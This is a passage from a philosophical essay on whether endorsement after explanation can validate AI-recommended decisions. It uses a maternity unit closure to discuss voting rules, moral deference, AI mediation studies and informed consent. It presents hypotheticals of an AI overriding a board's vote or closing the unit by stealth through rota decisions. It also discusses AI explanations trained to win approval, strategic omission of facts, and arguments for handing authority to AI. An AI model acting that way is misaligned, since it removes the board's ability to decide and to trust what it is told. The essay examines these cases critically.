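The endorsement criterion could require approval both before and after the decision. This would protect people from changes they would refuse now or regret later. However, it would reject the boring father's happy life, and for Cheragh it would reject both writing the novel and not writing it. Pyotr's earlier and later selves disagree about the land, so it would reject both giving the land away and keeping it, although he must do one or the other. The person's later judgment would also come too late to guide the choice, so in practice they would have to rely on a prediction of it.

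Requiring only the earlier endorsement is more practical. It leaves the choice with the person who has to make it, who can still consider testimony and expected regret. But a first-time parent may approve without understanding what they are approving, and the man who feared becoming boring would have refused a life that made him happy. It is therefore better to treat earlier endorsement as permission to go ahead than as proof that the decision is correct.

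Another option is to accept that the criterion gives no answer when the two verdicts conflict because the person's values have changed. On the constitutive reading, there may be no single correct decision, just as when two well-informed judges disagree. On the evidential reading, one choice may still be better, but the endorsements don't show which.

The most defensible position combines this admission with a requirement that the person endorse the decision beforehand. Pyotr's gift could then go ahead because he agreed to it knowing he might change his mind, and Anna could keep her promise without having to prove that the younger Pyotr was right.

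## Whose endorsement counts when judges disagree

The people who depend on a maternity unit need a joint decision, and they may still disagree after all of them have heard the same full explanation. This differs from Pyotr's case, in which one person held different views about the land at different times and no joint decision was needed.

Suppose nine judges hear the case for closing the unit. Five live near the larger hospital, two are obstetricians, and two are village women who would have a longer drive in labour. Both obstetricians and four of the five who live near the larger hospital endorse the closure. The village women and the fifth judge who lives near the larger hospital refuse. The endorsement criterion yields no result unless more explanation would end the disagreement or someone can justify a rule for settling it.

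### Why judges still disagree

A judge may have misunderstood the explanation. For example, a judge who hears that closure would prevent a third of serious complications might think that a third of all mothers have serious complications. More explanation can correct this.

Judges also have different background beliefs. The village women may remember an earlier closure after which the promised ambulances never came, and so doubt the AI's travel times. More explanation helps if it addresses that doubt, for example by showing them the ambulance contract, but it helps less if they distrust whoever supplies the evidence.

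Judges who accept every figure can still disagree about how many longer drives one prevented complication is worth, because their values differ. An explanation may help them better understand what a long drive or a complication is like, but there is little reason to expect them all to settle on the same number.

Finally, the judges have different interests. Those who live near the larger hospital lose nothing if the unit closes. More explanation may widen disagreement of this kind, because people learn exactly what they stand to lose. The board could check for it by asking each judge how they would vote if they lived somewhere else.

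A small experiment shows how much disagreement can remain when people share the facts. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) asked 21 people to judge whether a simulated agent was behaving respectfully as it gathered apples and rubbish among four orchards with different owners. The study explained the rules thoroughly, so that any differences would reflect opinions. Each participant then discussed their criteria with an AI, which suggested other criteria to consider. When all 21 labelled the same 50 scenes, their agreement was 0.336 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One participant cared only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven criteria each. The study didn't measure agreement before the conversations, so the result doesn't show whether reflection brought people closer together.

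### Six rules for a divided panel

The nine judges' votes lead to different outcomes under different rules.

| Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | Closure wins 6 to 3 |
| Weighted vote, with each village woman counting three times | Closure loses 7 to 6 |
| Unanimity | No endorsement |
| Veto for those who would have the longer drive | No endorsement |
| Verdict of the best-informed (the obstetricians) | Closure wins |
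| Separate answers for separate people | Each woman chooses a hospital, so the unit stays open |

Majority rule treats everyone equally, and Condorcet's jury theorem supports it when judges are usually right and err independently. But majority rule lets six people who may never use the unit outvote two who will.

A weighted vote can take account of this, though someone has to set the weights. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the weights depend on how strongly people say they feel, people gain by exaggerating. Accuracy is a firmer basis for the weights. Suppose that judges err independently, that wrong endorsements and wrong refusals are equally likely, and that half of all proposals are correct. The vote is then most accurate when a judge who is right with probability p has a weight of log(p ÷ (1 − p)). An obstetrician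 who is right 90% of the time would outweigh five people who are each right 60% of the time, but not six. This method works for complication rates, where researchers can measure p, but not for the worth of a longer drive, where nobody can.

If endorsement must be unanimous, no judge's refusal can be overruled. This rule reduces wrong endorsements but increases wrong refusals, as does requiring a verdict to hold under every wording. It also favours the existing arrangement. If the unit had closed last year and the question were whether to reopen it, a single refusal would keep it closed.

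A veto for those affected gives the final say to the people who bear the burdens of the decision, but it is hard to decide who they are. The village women would have the longer drive, but closure would also protect some women like them from complications, and nobody knows which ones. Women who will become pregnant next year have a stake too, as do patients at the larger hospital, whose wards would become busier.

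The case for following the best-informed judges is strongest on questions of fact. Obstetricians know more about complications than most people, though they may share professional blind spots. It is much less clear whether anyone has comparable expertise about values.

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for giving different people different answers. If 60% of raters like direct replies and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on their combined ratings will be direct with everyone. A model that adapts to each user could serve both groups. An AI could similarly advise one woman to use the local unit and another to use the larger hospital. But Gârbacea would keep shared standards wherever a choice affects other people, and the choice of where to give birth does. If most women left the local unit, its midwives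 might see too few births to keep up their skills, which would make the unit less safe for the women who still used it.

The endorsement criterion doesn't favour any of these rules. The judges could vote on which one to use, but they would still need a rule for counting that vote, because the village women would have good reason to choose the veto and the others to choose majority rule.

### Reasons that everyone could accept

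The village women might accept being outvoted if the case for closure rested on reasons they could not fairly reject. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon builds a theory of right and wrong on this idea, in which an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. He compares objections one person at a time, so many small burdens do not add up to outweigh one large one. In his example, a technician is receiving painful shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching.

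The test's result for the maternity unit may depend on what we compare. If we compare outcomes, the test seems to favour closure, since a serious complication is much worse for one woman than a longer drive is for another. We could instead compare what each woman faces beforehand. At the complication rates assumed earlier, each woman gets a longer drive in return for a reduction in risk of 2 in 1,000, and she might reasonably reject that. Philosophers disagree about which comparison to use. Under either one, a refusal counts only if it is reasonable, so someone still has to decide whether each judge's refusal is reasonable.

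Rawls similarly held that political power is legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse, on principles acceptable to them. Under his ideal of public reason, citizens should argue about constitutional essentials and basic justice on such principles. He limited the requirement to those matters and did not settle whether it applies more widely. If a health board adopted it, the board could cite complication rates to justify a decision, but not a religious doctrine about childbirth.

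The doctrine would be inadmissible even if it were true. Estlund (1998) stresses in *The Insularity of the Reasonable* that truth is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reason to count in this kind of justification. The test therefore concerns whether the board may impose a decision on people, whereas on the evidential reading it concerns whether the decision is correct. An AI could be right that the unit should close and still have no explanation that would justify forcing the closure on the village women.

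The same requirement counts against simply obeying the obstetricians. In later work, Estlund holds that authority needs a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. The philosopher Christopher Jay explains that this condition excludes rule by the wise, even if it would produce better decisions, because people can reasonably disagree about who the wise are.

They can also disagree about who is qualified to object. Estlund shows that the requirement alone cannot settle this. Suppose a justification needs the acceptance of everyone in a group, C. The rule that only C's acceptance matters is part of the justification, so every member of C must accept that rule too. Each member must therefore grant a right of rejection to everyone in C and to nobody else, which Estlund calls insularity. Redheads would fail this test because many of them would object to giving redheads a veto. But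 a close-knit religious sect might pass, as might a group of doctors who think only doctors' objections count, or a group of mothers who think only mothers' do.

Since several groups could pass, passing does not show that a group has authority over the others. Estlund concludes that defenders of the requirement must say that their claim about which group counts is true, as well as acceptable to that group's members. This is awkward for the constitutive reading, on which endorsement makes decisions correct, because the claim about whose endorsement counts must be correct for some other reason.

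### Accepting the reasons but not the decision

A panel's collective judgments can also contradict each other. Suppose three judges agree that the unit should close only if two things are true: it has more complications than the larger hospital has among similar women, and nothing short of closure would prevent them.

| | More complications? | Only closure would prevent them? | Close the unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
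| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The judges accept each premise by two votes to one but reject the closure by the same margin. Each judge is consistent, yet the panel has endorsed the whole explanation and rejected the decision that follows from it. Political theorists call this the discursive dilemma.

Judges can also all endorse a decision when most of them reject each explanation for it. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* gives the example of a legislature whose members all want to protect a natural habitat, but for different reasons, and a majority rejects each reason. Three judges might likewise all endorse the closure, one because of safety, one because of cost and one because of staff shortages, even though two of the three reject each explanation.

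These splits can be common. With two premises, if every combination of individual judgments is equally likely, the two ways of voting give different results about a quarter of the time in large groups. Adding premises to an explanation makes the problem worse. If a decision depends on six premises, and 89% of people accept each one independently, slightly less than half will accept all six. Voters could therefore accept every part of a more thorough explanation by a wide margin and still not endorse the decision.

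*Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, by List and Pettit, proves that when a group votes on connected questions like these, no procedure can simultaneously accept every possible combination of consistent individual judgments, count everyone equally, answer every question, treat all the questions alike and always produce a consistent result. A board can avoid this problem by voting only on the closure, but that leaves its reasons undecided. It can also vote only on the premises and deduce the decision from them, but that may commit it to a closure that most members oppose.

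Neither method is always more accurate. Suppose each of three judges is right about each premise 70% of the time, independently. If both premises are true, voting on the premises leads to closure 61% of the time, while voting directly on closure does so just under half the time. If only one premise is true, voting on the premises wrongly leads to closure 17% of the time, and voting directly does so 11% of the time. Voting on the premises therefore produces fewer wrong refusals but more wrong endorsements.

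Voting on premises also gives the explainer some control over the result. If the AI combined the two premises into one, that the unit has extra complications which only closure would prevent, the board would reject it two to one. A board that votes on premises should therefore agree on how to divide the argument before it knows how anyone will vote.

### Whether deliberation brings agreement

Such splits would matter less if people who heard the same explanation came to agree. Deliberative polls provide some evidence on whether they do. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing papers, and bring them together for a weekend. Participants discuss the issue in small groups, question rival experts, and then retake the survey.

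List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, analysed nine such polls covering 13 issues. They were interested in a problem that arises when a group has three or more options. Suppose the board can keep the full maternity unit, replace it with a smaller one run by midwives, or close it, and opinion is divided equally between three rankings:

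- full unit, midwife unit, closure
- midwife unit, closure, full unit
- closure, full unit, midwife unit

A majority then prefers the full unit to the midwife unit, the midwife unit to closure, and closure to the full unit, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome.

This cannot happen if people's preferences are single-peaked. That means the options can be placed in a line, here from most local care to least, so that everyone has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it. The favourite of the person in the middle then beats every alternative. People whose first choice is closure and second choice is the full unit don't fit this pattern.

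On average, the share of participants whose rankings fitted the best available line rose by about 10 percentage points after deliberation. Agreement on a favourite option rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. Participants seem to have come closer to agreeing on what the choice was about, but not on what to choose. Still, the option that would beat every other option changed in eight cases, so deliberation altered what these groups would have chosen.

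Preferences became easier to combine mainly on unfamiliar issues, such as electricity policy in Texas. On three issues that people had already argued about, including the future of a local airport, preferences became no easier to combine on average. They became easier to combine among participants who knew the most by the end, but harder among the rest. The future of a threatened maternity unit is probably more like the airport issue than the electricity one.

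James Fishkin, who developed deliberative polling, says in *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive — It's Empirical* (2025) that real examples show deliberation can reduce polarization. However, agreement would not prove that the explanation had worked. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues discuss the concern that group discussion makes opinions more alike, pushes them toward extremes or lets some members dominate.

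### An AI that looks for common ground

An AI can also help a group look for a position all its members will accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five. Each person privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to run a simulated election and showed members the top statements. Members ranked these and criticised the winner, which the AI then revised.

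Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. In one of the main experiments, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not move closer to agreement. In a citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, but opinions on Brexit did not change.

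This is good evidence that mediation can bring people together, but weak evidence that a shared explanation of the facts can. The assembly had no expert testimony, and the AI did not check facts. Its training also rewarded statements that people would endorse, which can favor persuasion over accuracy. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements caused the shifts. They also found that revised statements gave minority opinions slightly more weight than their share of the group, although opinions moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority.

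Some critics doubt that agreement is the right goal at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, recommends looking instead for meta-consensus, a shared understanding of how reasons bear on the options. Political scientists measure it by comparing each pair of participants:

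DRI = 1 − 2 × the average of |ρ(considerations) − ρ(preferences)|

DRI stands for Deliberative Reason Index, and each ρ measures how closely two people's answers match. Two judges lower the score if they weigh safety and distance the same way but rank the options in opposite orders, but not if their rankings differ as much as their weightings do. The mediator study measured whether people took the same side, so its results could reflect shared reasoning or just wording that people could accept.

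Mediation still takes participants' time, and *Habermolt* (2026) explores having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Flechtner's results are a reason for caution. In 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents, the agents began with about a third as much diversity of opinion as human assemblies. A board that consulted a panel of AI agents might never hear the village women's objection.

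### Waiting for agreement

If the judges remain divided, the board could wait. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* recommends inaction as the fallback for AI systems. Inaction may not be the best choice, but Irving and Askell hope it is safe, since it leaves people where they would be without a powerful AI. They accept that it isn't always possible. For example, a driver whose brakes have failed must steer left or right around an obstacle and has no time to consult anyone.

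The objection is that inaction also harms people. Women harmed at a unit that should have closed are no worse off than if the AI had never existed, but that is little comfort to them once the board has been told. Consultation can also be slow. Tessler and colleagues describe a reform of how the United States allocates donated kidneys, which patients, doctors and advocates helped to design. Doctors and patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years, during which people still needed kidneys.

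Whether to wait depends on what the board expects to learn. Suppose, as before, that a correct closure prevents ten serious complications a year and an incorrect one causes twenty. Suppose also that the decision will stand for the rest of a ten-year period and the AI is 80% likely to be right. Closing now prevents an average of 40 complications. Waiting a year prevents an average of 72 if the delay settles the question for certain, but only 36 if the board learns nothing and then closes the unit anyway. Even a delay that settles the question is worthwhile only if it lasts less than five years.

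Delay is therefore most useful when the judges disagree because of misunderstandings or doubtful facts. A year of ambulance records could show whether the village women were right to distrust the travel times. The records are much less likely to settle how many longer drives avoiding one complication is worth, and if the judges' interests conflict, they may still conflict at the end of the year.

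Irving and Askell also suggest choosing an action that is reasonable whichever side is right. The board could add night staff at the unit and pay for high-risk women to stay near the larger hospital before they are due. Both the obstetricians and the village women might endorse that, even if they never agree about closure. But if only closing the unit would prevent most of the complications, most would still happen under this compromise.

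## Accepting moral conclusions from an AI

Suppose a board can't agree on how many longer drives are worth accepting to prevent one complication, so it asks the AI. The AI answers that fifty is fair, gives its reasons, and recommends closing the maternity unit. A member who votes yes may have found the reasons convincing, or may trust the AI because it has been right before.

On the evidential reading, a vote based on trust adds no evidence. Suppose 80% of the AI's decisions are correct. Judges who follow the reasons endorse 90% of the correct decisions and 30% of the incorrect ones, while judges who trust the AI endorse everything. A decision endorsed by one of these judges is 92% likely to be correct if all of them follow the reasons and 85% likely if half do. If none do, the figure is 80%, the same as before the vote. On the constitutive reading, trust makes the test circular, because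 the closure would be correct because the board endorsed it, and the board would have endorsed it because the AI called it correct.

### Half-followed explanations

The philosopher Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, defines deference by what sustains a belief. A member who first believes the AI out of trust but later sees the reasons for themselves is no longer deferring. One way to tell is to ask whether the member would keep the belief if the AI turned out to have a poor record, since a belief based on the reasons should mostly survive.

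Endorsement after explanation is a poor test when someone follows only part of the explanation. Suppose the case for closure has six steps. A member understands four, but takes on trust the statistical adjustment for mothers' ages and the claim that a small risk of grave harm outweighs a certain inconvenience. The member might sincerely say that the reasons were convincing, but the conclusion depends on all six steps.

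What the member takes on trust also matters. Howell distinguishes several kinds of deference and ranks them from least to most troubling, as this table shows.

| Kind of deference | What the board might take on trust |
|---|---|
| Empirical | How many complications closure would prevent |
| Derivative | Whether safety or closeness to home, both of which the board values, matters more here |
| Derivative with ignorance | A verdict that the AI reached from the board's values without showing how |
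| Foundational | A value new to the board, such as a duty to spread risk equally between towns |

### What is wrong with moral deference

Philosophers call believing a moral claim because someone said it, without grasping the reasons, relying on moral testimony. The debate about it starts from four claims that are hard to hold together:

1. People may reasonably believe an expert about facts they cannot check.
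2. Some moral claims are true, and some people are better than others at recognising them.
3. If so, people may reasonably believe a moral expert in the same way.
4. There is something wrong with believing a moral claim only because someone said it.

The usual example of moral deference comes from Alison Hills. Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend and accepts the friend's answer that eating meat is wrong. Many philosophers find her deference troubling, as Sliwa notes in *Changing Minds and Hearts*, but have no objection to deferring about the tax code. Sarah McGrath presented this contrast in 2011 as a puzzle for moral realists.

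Some philosophers conclude that there are no moral truths to be expert about. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a less drastic explanation, which is that moral deference seems suspicious in the same way as deferring to someone no better placed than oneself. On that view, deferring to an AI that was clearly a better moral judge than the board should not seem suspicious.

Howell thinks the suspicion would remain. He imagines Google Morals, a phone app that answers moral questions as reliably as a map app gives directions. Relying on it still seems wrong, or at least less than ideal. Disagreement about morality doesn't explain this either. Almost everyone agrees that torturing people for fun is wrong, yet someone who had to look that up would seem worse than someone who looked up a controversial question.

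According to Hills, Eleanor lacks moral understanding, a grasp of why eating meat is wrong. Similarly, a board that deferred to the AI might know that the unit should close, but be unable to explain the decision to the mothers or tell whether the same reasons applied to the next small unit.

Howell replies with some invented characters. Sam has written one excellent dissertation defending utilitarianism and another attacking it. He asks the app which side is right, and can then explain its verdicts as well as anyone, but he still seems to lack something despite his understanding. Ursula is bad at explaining moral reasons, but she reliably does the right thing and has appropriate feelings about it, which is admirable even without understanding.

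Howell argues instead that the loss is one of virtue. A belief held on trust is largely isolated from the person's moral character, including the feelings and motives that normally go with such a belief. A board member who votes for closure on the AI's word, without coming to care about the complications, may lose interest after the vote and fail to notice that the promised ambulances are late.

He also considers the idea that working out right and wrong is everyone's job, much as a surgeon is supposed to know how to operate without a textbook. He rejects it because someone who distrusts their own moral judgment can reply that they never agreed to do that job. Board members did agree to do theirs, so the idea applies better to them than to people in general.

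Other philosophers defend deference. In *In defense of moral testimony*, Sliwa argues that moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. The board could then trust the AI about the fifty drives on the same terms as about complication rates. Enoch grants that moral deference seems "fishy" but argues in *Moral Deference* that people must minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, and so must sometimes defer. If the board gets 30 in 100 such trade-offs wrong and the AI gets 10 wrong, a board that insists on its own judgment makes 20 more bad decisions, and the women and babies bear the harm. Howell agrees that this risk may almost always outweigh the value of working out the answer oneself.

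Enoch's argument is hard to resist if the board knows those two error rates, but nobody can measure them for judgments about how much a longer drive matters. As a partial solution, Howell suggests testing an adviser on moral questions that one judges well and then trusting it on others. The board could check that the AI judges it wrong to close units in poor towns to keep those in rich towns open, though passing such an easy test would be weak evidence for the figure of fifty. Even when the board should defer, deferring can't test the AI, because the board then has no verdict of its own to compare with the AI's.

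### Checking for understanding

The endorsement criterion may not avoid this debate, because a board member can accept an explainer's reasons on trust, as with the two steps in the half-followed explanation. Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, discuss Tobias Steinig's claim that passing on reasons is argument or instruction, not testimony. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* defends the related view that a cooperative exchange can produce moral understanding. Both ideas still favour explaining a verdict over only announcing it.

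Hills lists six abilities that come with understanding why something is true. The person can follow someone else's explanation and give one in their own words. They can draw the conclusion when given the reasons and supply the reasons when given the conclusion, and they can do both for similar cases. A health service could turn these abilities into three questions, which each member would answer in writing without the AI's help:

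- **Restate the reasons.** Why should this unit close, and what is the best reason to keep it open?
- **Apply them to a new case.** Another unit has the same excess of complications, but its mothers would face a ninety-minute drive. Should it close too?
- **Say what would change the verdict.** What finding would make you vote the other way?

The last question goes a little beyond Hills's list. A member who answers "if the AI changed its mind" is deferring, and one who answers "if more night staff would prevent most of the complications" has grasped part of the argument. The service should mark answers for consistency with the member's own reasons, not for agreement with the AI. If someone supports closing the first unit because the extra drive is short, but would also close the second without giving another reason, the short drive was probably not what convinced them.

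The questions would also show where a member stopped following the explanation. The board could then ask a statistician to check the adjustment for age, and its members could discuss whether a small risk of grave harm outweighs an inconvenience that is certain to happen.

A member can pass this check and still be wrong. Howell describes Alastair, a skilled ethicist who has made one subtle mistake and defends the resulting view better than his critics can attack it. A board that had accepted a persuasive but false explanation would do equally well on the check. Ursula would probably fail, and so might an experienced midwife with excellent judgment. Sam would pass even though he let the app choose his moral theory. Before members hear the AI's view, the service should therefore also ask them how they would weigh drives against complications.

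### Studies of AI moral advice

People are not good at telling whether advice has influenced them. In 2023 Krügel and colleagues published an experiment using an early version of ChatGPT, which had argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save five. They showed each of 767 Americans one of these arguments, then asked for a moral judgment about such a case. Participants tended to side with the argument they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. About 80% said the argument had not affected their answer. The model is long obsolete, but the result is a reason not to rely on board members' reports of why they voted yes.

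In a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, 900 Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on everyday dilemmas as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column written by a philosopher. The dilemmas had no answer key, so the study measured how good the advice seemed to participants.

Neither study tested whether people understood the advice. Researchers could test this by giving some participants a verdict alone and others a verdict with sound or unsound reasons, then asking everyone the three questions.

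In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) expects people to resist AI moral advice when it differs from what they already believe, just as they tend to ignore experts on questions that aren't empirical. This is compatible with the experiments, because changing one's mind about an imaginary dilemma doesn't require giving anything up. Board members might accept the AI's view on small trade-offs too readily, yet reject a correct view that required them to give up something they valued.

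### The right to impose a correct conclusion

Suppose the AI controls the health service's budget and closes the unit after the board has voted to keep it open. Even if closure was correct and every board member later agrees, the AI made a decision that belonged to the board. Similarly, a neighbour who correctly thinks you drink too much has no right to pour away your wine. Legitimacy depends on who may decide and by what process, so a correct decision can still be illegitimate. Justifying the closure to the people it affects is one proposed condition of legitimacy.

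Endorsement can therefore be both evidence that a decision is right and permission to carry it out. A vote based on trust is poor evidence but may still give permission, since boards and parliaments often approve measures that few members fully understand. A panel of foreign obstetricians might understand the closure perfectly and provide good evidence for it, but would have no authority to approve it.

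AI companies argued publicly about this in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. According to Mills, they reason that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone else, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Mills also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke in favour of turning over "life-critical" decisions to AI, but thinks people will want to keep making many other decisions themselves, even if they make them less well than AI would.

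Executives at rival companies objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). His colleague Dean Ball had earlier told a Harvard audience that many people in the industry accept such a future because they think it is inevitable rather than good (The Harvard Crimson, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*).

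Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. Castro reports that Amodei distinguished AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing tasks such as designing a cancer drug, which he often supports. Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its story. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public statements, but thinks no AI company has a workable alternative to handover.

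All three main figures reject government by AI, at least publicly. It is harder to say where a task ends and governing begins. An AI that draws up midwives' rotas is doing a task, but if it keeps sending midwives to the larger hospital until the local unit can't open safely, it has closed the unit without a vote. The comparison with cars doesn't help much here, because people agree that crashes are bad and passengers still choose where to go, whereas the board's members disagree about what to aim for.

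Bentham's Bulldog supports handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs, on the grounds that they could be wiser, more virtuous and faster than people. The AIs would first have to show, among other things, that they were aligned, good at philosophy, willing to revise their values and reliable in lower-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog gives two replies to the objection that this would disenfranchise people. The first is that continued human control might disenfranchise far more digital minds. The second is that on some views a system of government is only as good as its decisions, which amounts to denying that legitimacy matters in itself.

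How much people would have to take on trust depends on whose values the AI used. Carlsmith thinks that there may be no objectively correct way to extend human ethics to new situations, but that people can still care about extending it in their own way. An AI that extended their ethics in that way would require what Howell calls derivative deference with ignorance. An AI that adopted new values because it found better arguments, as Bentham's Bulldog proposes, would require foundational deference.

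In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects that it is hard to see what role most people's consent would play. She quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people "determine to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned. This would apply an endorsement test once, to the AI, instead of to each decision. Teslo doubts that anyone could determine this, and a mistake would affect every decision that followed.

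Bentham's Bulldog compares giving an AI power with electing representatives, but voters can remove representatives. A health board could keep a similar power by letting the AI decide on closures for a trial year and reserving the right to reverse them. That right would be less useful for a closed maternity unit than for a changed rota, because the midwives might have found other jobs by the end of the year.

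## Informed consent in medicine as a precedent

When a health board votes on a closure that an AI recommends, it has few established rules to follow. Medicine's doctrine of informed consent provides rules for a similar situation, in which a doctor explains a treatment and the patient decides whether to have it, even though the patient could not have worked out the case for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the doctrine came to dominate clinical practice during the 20th century. It replaced an ethic of trust in doctors' decisions with one that tried to put patients in charge of their own care.

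Encyclopedia.com's *Informed Consent* lists the seven elements of consent that the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress identify. The patient must have the capacity to decide and must decide voluntarily. The doctor discloses the important information and recommends a plan, and the patient understands both. The patient then decides in favour of the plan and authorises the doctor to carry it out. The endorsement criterion requires only an explanation and an endorsement, so it doesn't require the judge to be competent or free to refuse.

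### Who decides what the patient hears

Early courts asked mainly whether the patient had agreed to the procedure. In *Salgo v. Leland Stanford Jr. University Board of Trustees* (1957), a man had lost the use of his legs after an X-ray examination of his aorta. The California court held that doctors must also disclose the facts a patient needs to consent intelligently, but it left them discretion over how much to say. Many courts later judged disclosure by professional custom, which required doctors to tell patients only what other doctors would.

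In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected that standard. A surgeon had not told a 19-year-old patient about a roughly 1% risk of paralysis from a back operation, and the patient became partly paralysed. The court held that doctors must disclose whatever a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant.

In Britain the older standard officially survived until the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes who was expecting her first baby. In diabetic mothers, the baby's shoulders get stuck during a vaginal birth 9–10% of the time. Her obstetrician did not mention this, although Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. The obstetrician thought the risk of grave injury to the baby was very small. She believed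 that most women who heard about the problem would ask for a caesarean section, which she thought was not in their interests. During the birth, the baby's shoulders got stuck, and he went short of oxygen for up to twelve minutes and developed cerebral palsy.

The obstetrician withheld the information because she expected an informed patient to refuse and thought that refusal would be wrong. The UK Supreme Court held that she had no right to do so. Estimating the likelihood of an injury may be a matter for experts, but the patient decides which risks to accept. Doctors must therefore disclose any material risk and any reasonable alternative. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The court cited the case of an Australian patient who was already blind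 in one eye, which made a risk to the other eye matter far more than usual.

Materiality is a more useful guide to the "best available explanation" than persuasiveness, because the explainer selects information by how much it matters to the choice. An explainer can apply this standard without knowing which choice is correct. But the standard relies on the explainer's honesty, since someone who can predict which facts would change a person's mind also knows which facts to leave out.

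The court allowed a few exceptions. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency, and they need not describe risks to someone who prefers not to hear them. They may also withhold information that would seriously harm the patient's health, but not merely because they expect the patient to choose badly.

To award damages, the court also had to decide what Montgomery would have chosen if her doctor had warned her. The trial judge had considered a warning about the tiny risk of grave injury and found that she would still have had a vaginal birth. The Supreme Court considered a warning about the much larger risk of the baby's shoulders getting stuck, and what might follow, and concluded that she would probably have chosen a caesarean. Anyone who claims that a person would endorse a decision after an explanation must likewise specify the explanation.

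### What patients understand

Disclosure does not guarantee understanding. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* pooled studies that questioned people who had consented to take part in medical research.

| What participants understood or could do | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Knew they could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| Understood the purpose of the study | 69.6% |
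| Understood the risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Knew that the study was comparing treatments | 62.9% |
| Could name at least one risk | 54.9% |

Only 62.4% of trial participants were free of the therapeutic misconception, the belief that a trial's procedures exist to give each participant the best care, when they may exist to answer a research question. A health board could make a similar mistake by assuming that an AI's explanation was meant to inform the board, when training had rewarded the AI for winning approval.

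The figure in the last row of the table is lower than the one for understanding risks, perhaps because naming a risk is harder than answering a question about one. In the studies that *The reality of informed consent* reviewed, between 53.6% and 96% of participants understood that taking part was voluntary. One study found 85% among urban participants and 21% among rural ones. All but one of the questionnaires relied on memory, and some researchers asked their questions as late as five years after consent. Some people may have forgotten what they once understood, so these figures probably understate how many did understand when they consented.

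Better explanations do help. A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that sets out a medical choice, gives evidence on the benefits and harms of each option, and helps people work out what matters to them. The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 studies with 107,698 participants. Jenkins reports in *Benefits of using decision aids highlighted in updated Cochrane review* that people who used the aids knew more, judged risks more accurately and chose options that more clearly matched their values. Their consultations were not substantially longer.

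How well a choice matches the patient's own values is a sensible measure of success when the choice is about that patient's body. The measure is less suitable for a closure, because a board member who cares little about rural women could meet it by choosing in line with that indifference. Decision aids also require researchers to have already worked out the benefits and harms. A board could use one to compare closure with extra night staff only if it had reliable figures for both.

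### Consent as a waiver

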